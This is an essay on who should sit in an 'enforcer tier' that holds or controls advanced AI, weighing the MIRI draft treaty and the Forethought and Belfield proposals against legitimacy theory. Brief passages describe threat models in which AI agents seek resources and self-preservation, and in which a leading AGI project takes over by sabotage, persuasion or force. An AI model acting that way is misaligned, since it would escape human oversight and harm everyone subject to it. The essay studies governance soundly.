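# Choosing and Legitimating the Members of an AI Enforcer Tier

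## The enforcer tier and the choice of its members

Several proposals for living safely with advanced artificial intelligence would let only a small group of states, companies or officials build or run the most powerful AI systems, or decide who may. The group would also stop anyone else who tries. An enforcer tier is a group of this kind, which holds advanced AI agents, or special powers over them, and keeps such agents from everyone else. An AI agent is a system that pursues goals over many steps with little supervision, rather than performing a bounded task on request. The excluded parties are the states, companies and people outside the tier who must live with the restriction.

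"Enforcer tier" is not an established term, and little has been written specifically about how to choose the members. The question comes up in draft treaties and plans for joint AI projects, which often cover membership in a paragraph and sometimes in a single list of countries. The choice matters because the members would have power over people who never chose them, and a well-engineered scheme could still fail because the wrong members run it or because nobody outside accepts their right to run it.

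### Services, agents and the need to stop some of them

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could arrive as a growing stock of services rather than as agents. Each service does a bounded task with bounded resources in a bounded time. In one of Drexler's examples, a superb translation system might need to know a great deal of history, chemistry and psychology, but its task would still be to turn one text into another, and optimising it for quality and efficiency would focus its computation on that task. Earlier writers had worried about agents that were single systems with open-ended goals in the world, able to rewrite themselves and likely to seek resources and self-preservation. Drexler expected the services to cover everything useful that such an agent could do, because they would include developing further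 services. There would then be little incentive to build a risky agent.

Drexler recognized that the risk, though small, is not zero. Unless someone imposes constraints, a range of services broad enough to be called "comprehensive" can also be used to build a dangerous agent for a customer who orders one. The customer might be malicious, or might only want a machine that makes as much money as it can, a kind of case that Drexler thought particularly difficult.

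It is also unclear which systems count as agents. Drexler allowed that no bright line separates agents from non-agents, that coupled services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it, and that stable, task-focused agents are themselves a kind of service. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) points to AI systems that already pursue goals in software engineering. Such a system is an agent by the ordinary definition and arguably a service by Drexler's, so a rule against agents needs somebody with the standing to decide which systems it covers.

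*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), a blog post by a critic who had discussed the model with Drexler, presents the main objection as a dilemma, in which powerful services are hard to make individually safe and weak ones are hard to combine into anything that competes with a unified agent. The critic expected agents to overtake the services eventually, and warned against relying on global coordination to prevent people from building them, because humans are generally bad at it. If that is right, the incentive to break a restriction on agents grows over time, and the restriction will not hold if it depends on everyone complying, so a few parties would have to be able to impose it. This is an argument for an enforcer tier, though the critic did not make it, and the same pessimism about human coordination applies to the tier's members.

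Drexler proposed that defenders prepare before dangerous agents exist. They would use high-level services to rehearse attacks and defences against each other, deploy well-resourced security services based on the results, and maintain surveillance and physical security measures indefinitely. Well-designed measures might be mild, while crude ones might require stringent limits on the physical resources people control. Drexler argued that with these preparations, superintelligent agents with aims unlike ours could exist without being able to take over.

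Drexler does not say who would run this system. He describes the security services as impartial and sets aside the "thorny" questions of human preferences and actions. He also leaves open what the idea would mean for constitutional order and how the interests of powerful, risk-averse actors might align. He takes no position on centralisation. Concentrating the strongest capabilities would make central control easier, while dividing them among organisations would make those organisations more transparent to one another and more dependent on one another. He sees serious difficulties with one candidate, a single agent with good values that takes control of the world, because people would neither agree on its values nor trust it, and powerful actors would move to pre-empt it. He names no state, agency or company in its place, and he does not ask that only the defenders have agents, so others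 have to add an enforcer tier with named members to his proposal.

### Two privileges and four tasks

Membership of a tier can bring two privileges. One is possession, the right to have the agents or other advanced systems the rule covers. The other is enforcement power, the right to decide what the rule forbids, to inspect and to punish. A member need not have both. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities, for example, but its inspectors own no weapons. Similarly, a state could enforce a ban on agents while also obeying it.

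Possessing agents that nobody else has is more dangerous than holding enforcement power, because a member could turn those agents on the excluded parties or on other members. Enforcement power carries the same risks as police power, since members may use it selectively or for commercial advantage.

Whether an enforcer tier needs its own agents depends on an unsettled technical question. Enforcers need none if Drexler is right that defenders with enough services and preparation can contain an agent. His critic expects agents to outpace services. In that case, enforcers with only services will eventually lose, so they must either have agents or catch every rogue project before it produces one. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies on catching projects early. It targets the training of new systems because, they argue, controls on use would have to be more invasive once a dangerous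 system exists.

In either case, the members must detect violations, decide what counts as one, stop the violator and keep their own systems safe. A membership that cannot do these things is a poor one, however fair it looks.

Detection alone is demanding. The draft treaty requires any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to be in a monitored facility. Finding clusters that small takes supply-chain records, intelligence services, power-consumption data, inspections on suspicion and whistleblowers. Detection also gets harder over time because, according to an estimate Scher and colleagues cite, the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls threefold each year. The clusters that need monitoring shrink at the same rate unless research stops too. Their treaty therefore also restricts research, and its members would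 have to keep track of the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the skills to continue it.

Decisions have to be quick because the technology changes and the thresholds go out of date. The draft lets the head of its technical body change the limits immediately where waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days without higher approval. Stopping a violator can mean withholding chips, imposing sanctions or, as a last resort, disrupting the project by other means. Members also need to secure their own models, because a leak would arm the people they are trying to restrain. Belfield (2024) reported in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no AI company then met even the third of five security levels drawn up at the research organisation RAND. At that level, a developer could probably thwart criminal syndicates and insiders.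 Protection against a determined state requires the fourth or fifth level.

No single kind of member can do all of this well. Large states have the spies and the means of coercion. The firms that make advanced chips, and the machines for making them, are in a few places, including Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. Much of the expertise needed to judge whether a training run is dangerous is in AI companies, which also have the most to gain from a lax judgement.

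### The right to enforce

A group that can do the enforcer tier's work does not necessarily have the right to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* describes one view on which legitimate authority, unlike merely effective authority, holds the right to rule and creates obligations in those it rules. Other philosophers hold that an authority may be permitted to issue commands that people have no obligation to obey. On this second view, a tier might be justified in stopping a company from building an agent even if the company has no obligation to obey it.

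In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane distinguish two meanings of "legitimacy" for institutions above the state. An institution has normative legitimacy when it has the right to rule. They take ruling to include making rules and trying to secure compliance by attaching costs to breaking them or benefits to following them. An institution has sociological legitimacy when people widely believe it has the right to rule. Buchanan and Keohane observe that disputes over the legitimacy of the World Trade Organization are typically about whether it has this right, not about what people believe. They also propose a test for the right to rule, called the Complex Standard.

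An enforcer tier could have either kind of legitimacy and lack the other. If its members hid a string of near-disasters in their own laboratories, the public might go on believing in their right to rule long after they had lost it. A careful and fair-minded body that a hostile government has discredited may still have the right to rule, but every inspection will meet resistance and cost more.

Legality is another separate matter. American controls on the export of advanced chips can be lawful in the United States, and a treaty can be valid among the states that signed it, but neither fact shows that those states have a right to decide what the rest of the world may build. Conversely, a tier might have good grounds to act in an emergency that no law yet covers.

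Legitimacy is worth distinguishing from justice, although some philosophers define it as a minimum of justice and people tend to conflate the two. One of the proposals for an AI tier illustrates the difference. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) concedes that its proposed list of founding countries is unjust to most of the world's population, but maintains that the project would be more legitimate than an American one and less legitimate than one led by the United Nations. These claims are consistent if legitimacy comes in degrees and a body can have a fair amount of it without being just.

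Belfield means more by the word. He calls a project legitimate if people can and do widely accept it as fair, appropriate or right, and if it distributes the benefits of advanced AI broadly. Actual acceptance is sociological legitimacy, while a broad distribution of benefits is closer to justice. He adds that the changes may be so profound that they need democratic consent, which is closer to a right to rule. Still, a project could meet most of his definition before anyone had shown that it was entitled to exclude others.

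### Three designs with named members

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Forethought's plan and Belfield's plan are specific enough about their members to test ideas on. None was written in response to Drexler, and none draws the line where he did. All three restrict AI mainly by the amount of computation used to train a system, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), whether or not the system is an agent. Forethought's plan is aimed at artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines to include a "collection of systems" that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. That definition would cover Drexler's services. Because these enforcer tiers are for advanced AI in general, conclusions about them carry over to a ban on agents only with some care.

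The MIRI draft, from November 2025, sets up an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China. The council determines policy, adopts the budget, approves inspections on suspicion and appoints the head of the technical body. The draft forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors must be physically present at the facility and approve in writing before training starts. Despite these powers, the United States and China are bound by Article I, which forbids every party to develop or deploy superintelligence. The draft defines superintelligence by the ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Everyone who signs gets a lesser privilege, since only parties may own or operate AI chips and chip factories that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them.

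The authors chose the United States and China because the two countries lead in AI and no agreement works without them. They estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without worldwide enforcement would probably last a couple of years before the next contender caught up. They also want few members so that the agreement can change quickly. The authors leave further seats open to negotiation, in which they expect bargaining strength to count.

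"Intelsat for AGI", published by the research organisation Forethought in January 2026, proposes an international project whose members would possess the AGI it builds. The project, named after the international satellite organisation, would build AGI and eventually superintelligence through companies under contract. Nine countries would be founding members, with rights that later members lack. Five of them (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) form the Five Eyes intelligence alliance and already have arrangements for sharing secrets. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are included because the supply of advanced chips depends on them. Members would agree to stop frontier training (the largest training runs) outside the project, except with the project's approval and under its oversight. The draft treaty text sets the limit at 10^27 FLOP, a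 thousand times the MIRI ceiling.

Other governments and companies may join by buying equity and accepting the rules, but companies receive only profits, not votes. Votes are allocated by equity, and the United States holds a majority. China may join on these terms but is not a founder, because the author presumes Washington would refuse. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but is not a founder either, because leaving it out might make China more likely to join. The author calls the note a work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

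Belfield's paper, written in September 2024 and published in 2025, proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and leading Western companies. By allies he means liberal democracies such as the United Kingdom, members of the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. The companies could include Nvidia, TSMC, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. He prefers to compare the partnership to the F-35 fighter programme, which the United States leads while partner states share the costs and receive graded access. The US government would probably be the primary decision-maker in the AI partnership. Allies and companies would receive notice, give their views and could leave. He rules out a joint project with China as neither feasible nor desirable, mainly because of espionage and theft.

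The partnership would hold the most advanced systems, but others would do much of the enforcing. An international agency would certify national regulation, and chip-exporting states would refuse the best chips to countries without a certified regime. Private developers would not be banned from frontier training, but the newest chips would go to the partnership first, and perhaps only to the partnership. For an excluded company, this might have much the same effect as a ban.

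### From a criterion to a seat

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues gives China half the council, Forethought's plan invites it to buy in, and Belfield's plan leaves it out. These proposals apply different criteria for membership. Scher and colleagues rely on the capability criterion, which gives membership to those who have the most advanced AI or control what is needed to build it. Belfield and Forethought combine capability with the trustworthiness criterion, under which a good safety record or form of government suggests that a member will use the power well. None of them starts from the representation criterion, which would arrange membership so that the people affected have a voice, or from the consent criterion, which would have those who will be bound grant both membership and authority.

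In practice, the founders tend to apply the criterion to themselves. Forethought imagines that a small coalition of democracies forms first, reaches an agreement with the United States and only then invites others. From then on, the members may reject a willing applicant, and they decide which non-members are in good standing.

Choosing the members does not determine how much power each one has. A seat may carry a veto, a vote weighted by money, or only a right to be consulted, and members with the same title can have very unequal influence.

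The tier also needs acceptance by the excluded parties, or by enough of them that it is not permanently at odds with most of the world. Scher and colleagues expect other countries to sign once they understand the danger, with sanctions available for the reluctant. This may well produce signatures, but signing under threat of sanctions is weak evidence that a country accepts the tier's right to rule.

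The last step is to review the choice of members, because they may stop meeting the criteria they were chosen on. The leading developer may fall behind, or a trusted democracy may elect a government that dismantles its democracy. Forethought would make its treaty interim and require a definitive settlement within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. In Belfield's partnership, the check is that a dissatisfied ally can leave and take its money, engineers and part of the chip supply with it. Excluded parties don't have this check, because they have nothing to withdraw.

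## When an international body has the right to rule

The excluded parties may have nothing to withdraw, but they can still ask why they should obey. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Authority*, theories about the legitimacy of international bodies tend to fall between requiring some form of global democracy and requiring the consent of states. The Complex Standard lies in between. Buchanan and Keohane devised it in 2006 for bodies that make rules without being governments, such as the World Trade Organization, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the UN Security Council. They later applied it to the Security Council in detail. The Council is probably the existing body most like an enforcer tier, since it can authorise the use of force and gives five states privileges that no other state has.

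### A lower bar than justice

Everyone may agree that the world needs a body to govern trade or security, and that any of several designs would be better than nothing, but still disagree sharply over which design is fair. This makes the choice different from a rule about which side of the road to drive on, where hardly anyone has a moral view. If each party supports only the body it considers most just, no body gets enough support to work. For Buchanan and Keohane, judgements of legitimacy solve this problem by letting people who disagree about justice agree that a particular body is good enough to support.

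The two authors give a further reason not to make justice the test. Even if everyone agreed on what justice requires, withholding support from every unjust body would be self-defeating, because progress towards justice depends on working institutions. Anyone who judges a body legitimate but flawed should try to reform it and not obstruct it in the meantime.

Self-interest and fear can also produce compliance. But interests change and threats are not always credible, so Buchanan and Keohane expect support to be more stable when it rests on moral reasons. An enforcer tier that relied on withholding chips, for example, would lose its leverage over any country that learned to make them.

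The moral reasons have to be content-independent, meaning they are reasons to comply with a rule whatever one thinks of the rule itself. For example, a person who joins a club and agrees to follow its rules has a reason to follow even the ones that seem pointless. Buchanan and Keohane hold that a body has the right to rule if it is morally justified in making rules and trying to secure compliance, and if the people subject to the rules have content-independent reasons to comply or at least not to interfere.

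A tier would depend heavily on such reasons because many of its rules would look arbitrary. Suppose a laboratory wants to train a medical model slightly above the permitted size, and its engineers are sure the model is harmless, as it may well be. If the danger of that training run were the only reason to respect the limit, they would have no reason to stop.

The content of a ruling can still matter in extreme cases. In a later paper, *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, Buchanan and Keohane imagine the European Court of Human Rights ruling that states may strip their Roma citizens of all civil and political rights. They hold that nobody would have any content-independent reason to comply with such a ruling, not even one outweighed by other considerations. They would presumably say the same of an enforcer tier's decision to license one of its members to build agents for conquest.

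### The six criteria

Three of the criteria concern what a body does. Minimal moral acceptability means that it does not persist in serious injustice, by which Buchanan and Keohane chiefly mean violating human rights. Because people disagree about the full list of human rights, Buchanan and Keohane count only the least controversial ones, such as physical security, subsistence and freedom from slavery and forced occupations. A body does not fail this criterion merely because it leaves some good undone. They warn against "duty dumping", which is assigning a duty to an institution just because it has the resources and nobody else is acting.

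Comparative benefit means that the body provides something valuable that people could not otherwise get. Even if it does, its legitimacy is in doubt if an alternative would do significantly better, would be morally acceptable and could replace it without excessive expense or disruption. A slightly better alternative is not enough to raise that doubt, because no institution would be stable if it were.

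A body has institutional integrity when its conduct reasonably matches its declared goals and procedures. Buchanan and Keohane give the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme, which let Iraq sell oil to buy food while under sanctions, as one example of a failure. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and his associates. Buchanan and Keohane also cite the political scientist Randall Stone's finding that the IMF in the 1990s relaxed its lending rules for countries with rich and powerful patrons.

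Outsiders often cannot tell whether a body meets these criteria, so the other three concern information. The body should produce reliable information about what the parties need to coordinate on. Its workings should be transparent to those who hold it to account, in a form they can readily obtain and understand. And it should be able to revise its terms of accountability, which specify who may hold it to account, by what standards and in whose interests. Revision matters in cases like the World Bank, which has traditionally been highly accountable, but to its biggest donors. Challenging such an arrangement requires information to reach people with no official role in it, such as campaigners and journalists.

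Outsiders can also use openness as a proxy for facts they cannot check. They may find it very hard to prove that an institution is ineffective or breaking its own rules, but they can easily see that it refuses to answer questions. Buchanan and Keohane compare such an institution to a used-car seller who will not let a mechanic examine the car. Both think persistent refusal is enough to presume that the institution is illegitimate.

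The more of the substantive criteria a body satisfies, and the more fully, the stronger its claim to legitimacy, but none of them is a strict condition. Buchanan and Keohane call them "counting principles", a term from the philosopher John Rawls. In the 2006 version, they also presume that a legitimate body has the continuing consent of democratic states. They reject requiring the consent of all states, partly because that would give tyrannies a veto.

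In the conference paper *The politics of legitimacy in international institutions*, Karlsson Schaffer (2010) objected that Buchanan and Keohane's account amounts to a list of good liberal values, with no ranking for cases where they conflict. He also argued that they treat political disagreement as a lack of knowledge. In his view, people dispute what a global institution is for because they want different things, not because they lack information, and after the discussion someone still has to make a decision that binds the losers.

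Buchanan and Keohane's 2006 paper contains part of an answer. They list moral disagreement separately from lack of factual knowledge, and they do not promise that information will end it. They want institutions that let people continue the argument on an informed basis. This doesn't settle who takes part in the argument or who makes the final decision. If a body enforces its rules while the argument continues, its members in practice make that decision.

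### The Security Council as a test case

The Council does badly on openness because its most important negotiations are secret. Buchanan and Keohane, who describe it as essentially a great-power club, do not dispute that it needs the secrecy. If its members had to negotiate in public, they would try to impress outside audiences and reach fewer agreements, and the Council would fail on comparative benefit.

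Accountability is also weak. The UN Charter puts no constitutional check on the Council's actions, no court can review its decisions, and the permanent members most likely to block a humanitarian intervention are too powerful to suffer much for it. The paper rates the Council higher on revision, since protecting human rights has become a larger part of its mission. But the permanent members' veto remains firmly in place, and the paper finds no compelling moral justification for it.

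The Council's record is better on the substantive criteria. Forces under UN command have not shown a systematic pattern of serious abuse, although the UN gave logistical support to Congolese troops who committed mass rape and murder. The Council's record on integrity is mixed. It does not seem consistently corrupt, but it claimed to protect people and took no serious steps to stop mass killing in Bosnia, Rwanda, Darfur and Congo.

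Comparative benefit is the hardest to judge because it depends on what would have happened without the Council. Buchanan and Keohane give the Council little credit for the decline in the scale and destructiveness of war after 1950, because nuclear weapons and changing attitudes to war could explain it. They base their favourable judgement on systematic studies that found peacekeeping had positive net effects.

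They conclude that the Council is legitimate, though highly flawed in many respects, because it does some good and seldom does serious wrong with its own forces. This verdict is lenient, since the Council negotiates in secret and answers to no court.

Scherz and Zysset, in *The UN Security Council, Normative Legitimacy and the Challenge of Specificity*, dispute the Council's mark for revision. They agree that the Council's goals have changed, but argue that its terms of accountability have barely changed. A Charter amendment needs the votes of two thirds of the General Assembly and then ratification by two thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Council. No proposal to change the Council's membership has succeeded since 1965, when the number of elected seats rose from six to ten. Chesterman (2025) wrote that even modest procedural reforms run into the political reality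 of entrenched permanent members.

Scherz and Zysset also find the Council's procedures partly adequate for decisions about particular conflicts, but not for general rules that bind every state, such as those it has made on terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. They would leave such rules to the General Assembly. The members of an enforcer tier would want both to stop particular projects and to set limits for everyone, but a good record of stopping dangerous projects would not entitle them to set the limits.

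### Legitimate without being the only one allowed to act

A body has exclusive legitimacy in a domain if it is legitimate there and nobody else may act there without its authorisation. The Security Council has a legal claim to this position on the use of force for humanitarian ends. Buchanan and Keohane deny that it has the moral one, and their argument has four premises:

1. The Council has sometimes failed to authorise justified interventions against genocide and other mass atrocities, and there is no evidence that this has changed. By claiming sole authority, it also obstructs states that would act.
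2. The Council has little prospect of substantial improvement, because it lacks systematic procedures for accountability and the veto resists reform.
3. If an institution repeatedly fails at one of its main justifying functions, obstructs others who would perform it and is unlikely to improve, others may try to develop a better institution. They need a reasonable chance of success and an acceptably low risk of bad side effects.
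4. At least one alternative to the Council meets those two conditions.

It follows that others may try to build an alternative, even though the Council remains legitimate.

The last premise needs a real example of a group that could supplement the Council without overthrowing it. The paper doubts that a coalition of democracies would do, mainly because Russia and China would regard it as hostile. It prefers "precommitment regimes", in which a democratic government authorises chosen states in advance to intervene on its territory if, for example, a coup overthrows it. A legitimate government could revoke the authorisation at will, and any nine of the Council's fifteen members could void the agreement, with no member able to veto that decision. The Council could also pre-empt the intervention by acting itself. The paper admits that the chosen states might not keep their promise to intervene,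 but the proposal still makes the premise plausible. A government worried about losing control of an AI project could make a similar agreement with states able to shut the project down.

### Benefits and harms of a tier

An enforcer tier could probably pass the test of minimal moral acceptability, at least in theory. A limit on training runs does not violate anyone's physical security or subsistence. Keeping track of thousands of researchers, as the MIRI draft would require, is intrusive but arguably does not violate any right on the test's short list. Repeated attacks on data centres that killed their staff would violate the right to physical security.

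The warning against duty dumping is less helpful to a tier than to other institutions. Suppose its members have AI systems that could cure a disease, but they do not share them. An ordinary institution does not commit a serious injustice merely by failing to provide something it could. But the tier would also be stopping others from building the same systems, so people dying of the disease would have a complaint against it that they would not have against a bystander.

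Comparative benefit is as hard to judge for the tier as it is for the Security Council, because nobody can observe the world without the tier. The tier's benefit depends on how likely a disaster would otherwise be, and informed people disagree widely about that. For choosing members, it is more useful to compare the tier with other possible tiers. If Drexler is right that defenders need no agents, a tier without agents would give much the same protection with less danger of abuse, so a tier with agents would have a weak claim to rule.

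Karlsson Schaffer also asks who receives the comparative benefit. In his example, an institution for preventing irregular migration might benefit the governments of rich destination countries and of poor countries of origin while harming the migrants. A tier's benefits would be similarly uneven. Everyone gains if it prevents a catastrophe, but the profits and military advantages of advanced AI would go mainly to the members. A tier could therefore provide a large total benefit and still leave some excluded parties worse off than they would be with different members.

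A tier that justified itself by safety would find it hard to maintain integrity, because its members could also use their agents to win markets. The IMF's record suggests a milder failure, in which inspectors go easy on a company because a powerful member protects it.

### Secrecy

A tier would have good reasons to keep secrets. Publishing its models would give the excluded parties what the tier exists to keep from them, and publishing its methods for finding hidden clusters would help people hide clusters.

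Buchanan and Keohane want a very strong but rebuttable presumption of transparency. They argue that further public discussion can correct the harm from too much openness, whereas the public cannot respond democratically to secret action by officials who do not answer to it. The first half of this reasoning fails for an advanced AI model, because discussion cannot undo the model's release. The exception should be narrow, however, because the reasoning still holds for most of what a tier does, including its votes, its grounds for refusing permission, the number of its inspections and, with some details removed, accidents in its members' laboratories.

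The Security Council has gone well beyond a narrow exception. According to *United Nations Security Council Terrorism and the Rule of Law*, the Council's early sanctions lists came with no criteria for listing a person and no way for that person to challenge the decision. A state that wanted to help a listed citizen could not see the information behind the listing unless it sat on the Council. A company accused of hiding a training run could be in the same position if its government were outside the enforcer tier and could not see the evidence.

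Total openness is not necessary, however. Scherz and Zysset think the Council now discloses enough to provide a basis for legitimacy, through annual reports to the General Assembly, briefings for non-members about private meetings and contact with non-governmental organisations. The used-car comparison also suggests a compromise for the most sensitive material. The buyer needs a trusted mechanic to examine the engine, but doesn't need the seller to publish its design. A tier could let the excluded parties choose inspectors, who would see the secrets and report only on whether the members were keeping their own rules. Their reports would give the tier's existing overseers better information, but would be less useful to people who want different overseers, because those people have to make their case in public.

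### The stronger right that a tier would claim

Even a tier that met all six criteria might not have the right it needed. In a note to the 2006 paper, Buchanan and Keohane set aside a stronger conception of legitimacy that philosophers usually apply to states. On this conception, subjects have a moral obligation to comply with every rule, and the ruler may use coercion both to secure compliance and to exclude others from its domain. Buchanan and Keohane think this demands too much of international bodies, most of which have no means of coercion and claim a weaker kind of authority. But an enforcer tier would coerce and exclude, and the Complex Standard was not designed to justify either.

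A defender of the tier could reply that the Security Council also authorises force, and that Buchanan and Keohane found that it met the same standard. This helps to some extent, since it shows that they think a coercive institution can meet the standard. But the Council relies on states for troops, and those states can refuse, while members of a tier with their own agents might need no one's cooperation. Buchanan and Keohane also found the Council legitimate only in the non-exclusive sense.

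Scherz's *Tying Legitimacy to Political Power* offers a way to estimate how much more a tier would have to do. She argues that minimal standards like Buchanan and Keohane's do not fit powerful institutions, because the power to set rules threatens people's control over their own lives and their say in the rules they live under. The threat grows when an institution governs more issues, when those issues matter more to people's lives, when its rules apply more directly, and when its actual impact, including side effects, is greater.

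She sorts institutions into three levels. Those at the lowest level, such as the International Telecommunication Union, which handles narrow technical coordination, must respect human rights and have the consent of democratic states. Institutions at the middle level must also make a credible effort to prevent their rules from undermining human rights, and must let those affected contest decisions and take part in deliberation. Institutions are at the highest level if their rules apply directly and they score high on at least one of the other dimensions, as the European Union does. They must protect human rights against violations by others, represent people through democratic states, and grant participation rights to both individuals and states.

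A tier would very likely belong at Scherz's highest level. Under the MIRI draft, for example, inspectors at the facility decide whether a training run may start. Even if governments had to formally adopt a tier's rules, Scherz would treat the rules as direct if refusing them was almost impossible. The subject is also clearly important. None of the three designs gives the excluded parties the kind of participation rights she has in mind, so all three would fall well short. But her levels are only a framework. She does not say exactly how to weigh the four dimensions, and she allows that an institution's purpose also affects the standards it should meet. *Legitimacy beyond the state* (Adams, Scherz and Schmelzle, 2019) develops this theme for institutions that do not work like states.

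Buchanan later moved in a similar direction. On his "metacoordination view", as Scherz reports it, legitimacy judgements are a way for people to converge on an institution worth supporting, and the criteria depend on the risks and benefits of giving that institution power. This partly answers the complaint that one minimal standard cannot fit every institution, but Scherz replies that the view does not specify which risks count, or for whom. Maffettone and Ulas (2019), in *Legitimacy, metacoordination and context-dependence*, are sympathetic to the approach but find that it does not specify clearly enough whose agreement is needed. This gap is serious for an enforcer tier, because criteria that only the states with large AI industries had to accept could be much easier to meet than criteria that everyone had to accept.

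The claim to exclude others also needs to be split into parts. A tier would forbid others to build agents, and it might also forbid them to enforce that rule or to decide what it covers. Buchanan and Keohane's argument about the Council is about inaction. If a tier ignored a dangerous project because one of its own members was running it, the argument would support the excluded states in developing another body to stop the project. It would not support a body that licensed agents the tier had rightly forbidden, because that would defeat the purpose of the rule.

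The excluded states would have trouble with the fourth premise, however, because they would need a reasonable chance of success against members with advanced agents and a low risk of starting a war or an arms race. A strong enough tier could make both impossible, and would then keep its exclusive position because it was too dangerous to challenge. Scherz and Zysset identify a particular problem when an institution helps to keep its alternatives unfeasible. The absence of rivals should not count in a tier's favour if the tier prevented them. Rivals may also be beneficial, since Faude and Große-Kreul (2020) argue in *Let's Justify! How Regime Complexes Enhance the Normative Legitimacy of Global Governance* that overlapping institutions can make global governance more legitimate.

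### Whether an emergency lowers the bar

People who expect advanced AI to kill everyone may find these requirements irrelevant, and they can find support in the 2006 paper. Buchanan and Keohane allow that in extraordinary circumstances an institution could fail one or two of the substantive criteria and still be legitimate. This requires that no alternative institution is feasible and accessible, that the situation without any institution is "sufficiently grim", and that there is reason to believe the institution has the resources and political will to correct its failing. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, goes further in one respect, arguing that international institutions can have some legitimacy on instrumental grounds alone, without democracy or agreement under free and fair conditions.

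If the MIRI paper is right about superintelligence, the situation without a tier is bad enough to satisfy any version of this argument. That is a reason to have some tier, but it does not favour one membership over another, because the danger of having no tier is the same whether the proposed founders are two countries or nine. A proposed membership qualifies for the lower bar only if no fairer and equally effective membership is available.

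Founders may claim that no broader group is possible because an indispensable country would refuse to join one, as Forethought presumes the United States would if China were a founder. Such a refusal limits what anyone can build, and it might justify going ahead with a narrow tier. But Scherz and Zysset caution that powerful actors' lack of political will should not create binding obligations for others. The country that refused could hardly claim that its own refusal gave the excluded parties a duty to obey.

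Forethought's deadline for replacing its interim treaty gives some reason to expect that the condition about correcting the failing would be met. But members who have had sole possession of advanced agents for several years might be less willing to give up their privileges, and harder to compel, than when they agreed to the deadline. To rely on the emergency argument, a tier would need arrangements for correcting the failing that still worked after its members had become stronger.

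The kind of failing also matters. Buchanan and Keohane say that important protections for basic human rights might excuse a lack of integrity if the alternatives were even less acceptable, but that gradual progress in freeing trade could not excuse human rights abuses. By that reasoning, a serious danger from AI could excuse a tier that enforced its rules inconsistently. It is much less clear whether such a danger could excuse violations of basic rights, and Buchanan and Keohane give no example in which it does.

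Their exception also covers only the substantive criteria, so the need for information remains. An emergency arguably increases that need, because the members' own laboratories and intelligence services would hold much of the evidence of danger, and the members would gain from exaggerating the threat. Excluded parties would have good reason to doubt that the emergency is real if nobody they trust could check the evidence.

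## Membership by capability

The capability criterion gives membership to whoever has the chips, the spies and the best models, because even an excluded party that doubts the emergency has to take them into account. Scher and colleagues applied this criterion to their two-country council, and Forethought applied it in part.

### Power to enforce and power to defeat

The simplest argument for the criterion is that enforcement needs power. Enforcers must find hidden clusters, cut off chip supplies and, in the worst case, disrupt a project that a government is protecting. An agreement between Uruguay and Switzerland could set the same limits on training as one between the United States and China, but everyone else could ignore it. Scher and colleagues believe that a coalition led by the United States and China could bring other potential developers into the agreement, or suppress their work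 enough to remove the threat.

A separate argument is that membership must include anyone who could defeat the rule. If only cautious developers stop, the others will continue, and the halt will last only until one of them catches up. Scher and colleagues therefore hold that American and Chinese strategic interests "must be accommodated".

These arguments lead to different lists of members. Plenty of states might one day be able to defeat a rule that they could never enforce. For example, a reckless government with one large data centre and a stolen model might manage it, but no one would want that government as an inspector. "Inside the rule" is also ambiguous, since a state can be subject to a limit without helping to set it. The argument about defeat shows only that a state able to defeat the rule has to comply with it. Scher and colleagues would win most states over with security benefits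 and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and would reserve sanctions for reluctant states. That is unlikely to be enough for the United States or China. Nobody can make them stop, so they get seats in exchange for complying. The exchange may well be worthwhile, but it has little to do with how well either country would govern.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that outsiders would find it harder to challenge a group of governments than a single country that led in AI. Other countries could threaten a single leader with war, or withhold essential components for making chips, until it shared its model. A group would have more hard power and fewer potential adversaries, and it could include the whole chip supply chain.

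In the same note, Forethought considers a future in which nobody chooses the members. If AI systems improved themselves fast enough, the first project to build AGI could gain such a lead that it became a de facto world government, able to block rivals by sabotage, persuasion or force. Forethought calls this speculative and holds its conclusions weakly. But if it happened, capability would determine membership regardless of any treaty, and a membership rule would matter only if governments had used it earlier to decide who took part in the leading project.

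### When being good at a job gives a right to it

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known argument that competence can justify authority. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he held that an authority is normally justified when its subjects act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by deciding for themselves. The directives should be based on those reasons, and should then replace the subjects' own weighing of them.

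Suppose a tier's technical staff have seen the results of thousands of training runs, including near-accidents that developers hid from one another. A laboratory has seen only its own results. It has a strong reason not to cause a catastrophe, and it would probably avoid one more reliably by following the tier's limit than by trusting its own engineers. On Raz's view, this gives the limit authority over the laboratory. Raz also emphasized coordination. Several companies may each want to slow down provided the others do, but none can arrange this alone. A tier could, but only if it had real power, because no company would slow down at the request of a body that its rivals ignored.

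This criterion favours the powerful less than they might hope. The relevant abilities are judging which projects are dangerous and coordinating everyone's actions. A large air force may help with coordination, but not with judgement. Even highly competent members would not be helping their rivals act on the rivals' own reasons if they set the limit just above their own models and just below their rivals'.

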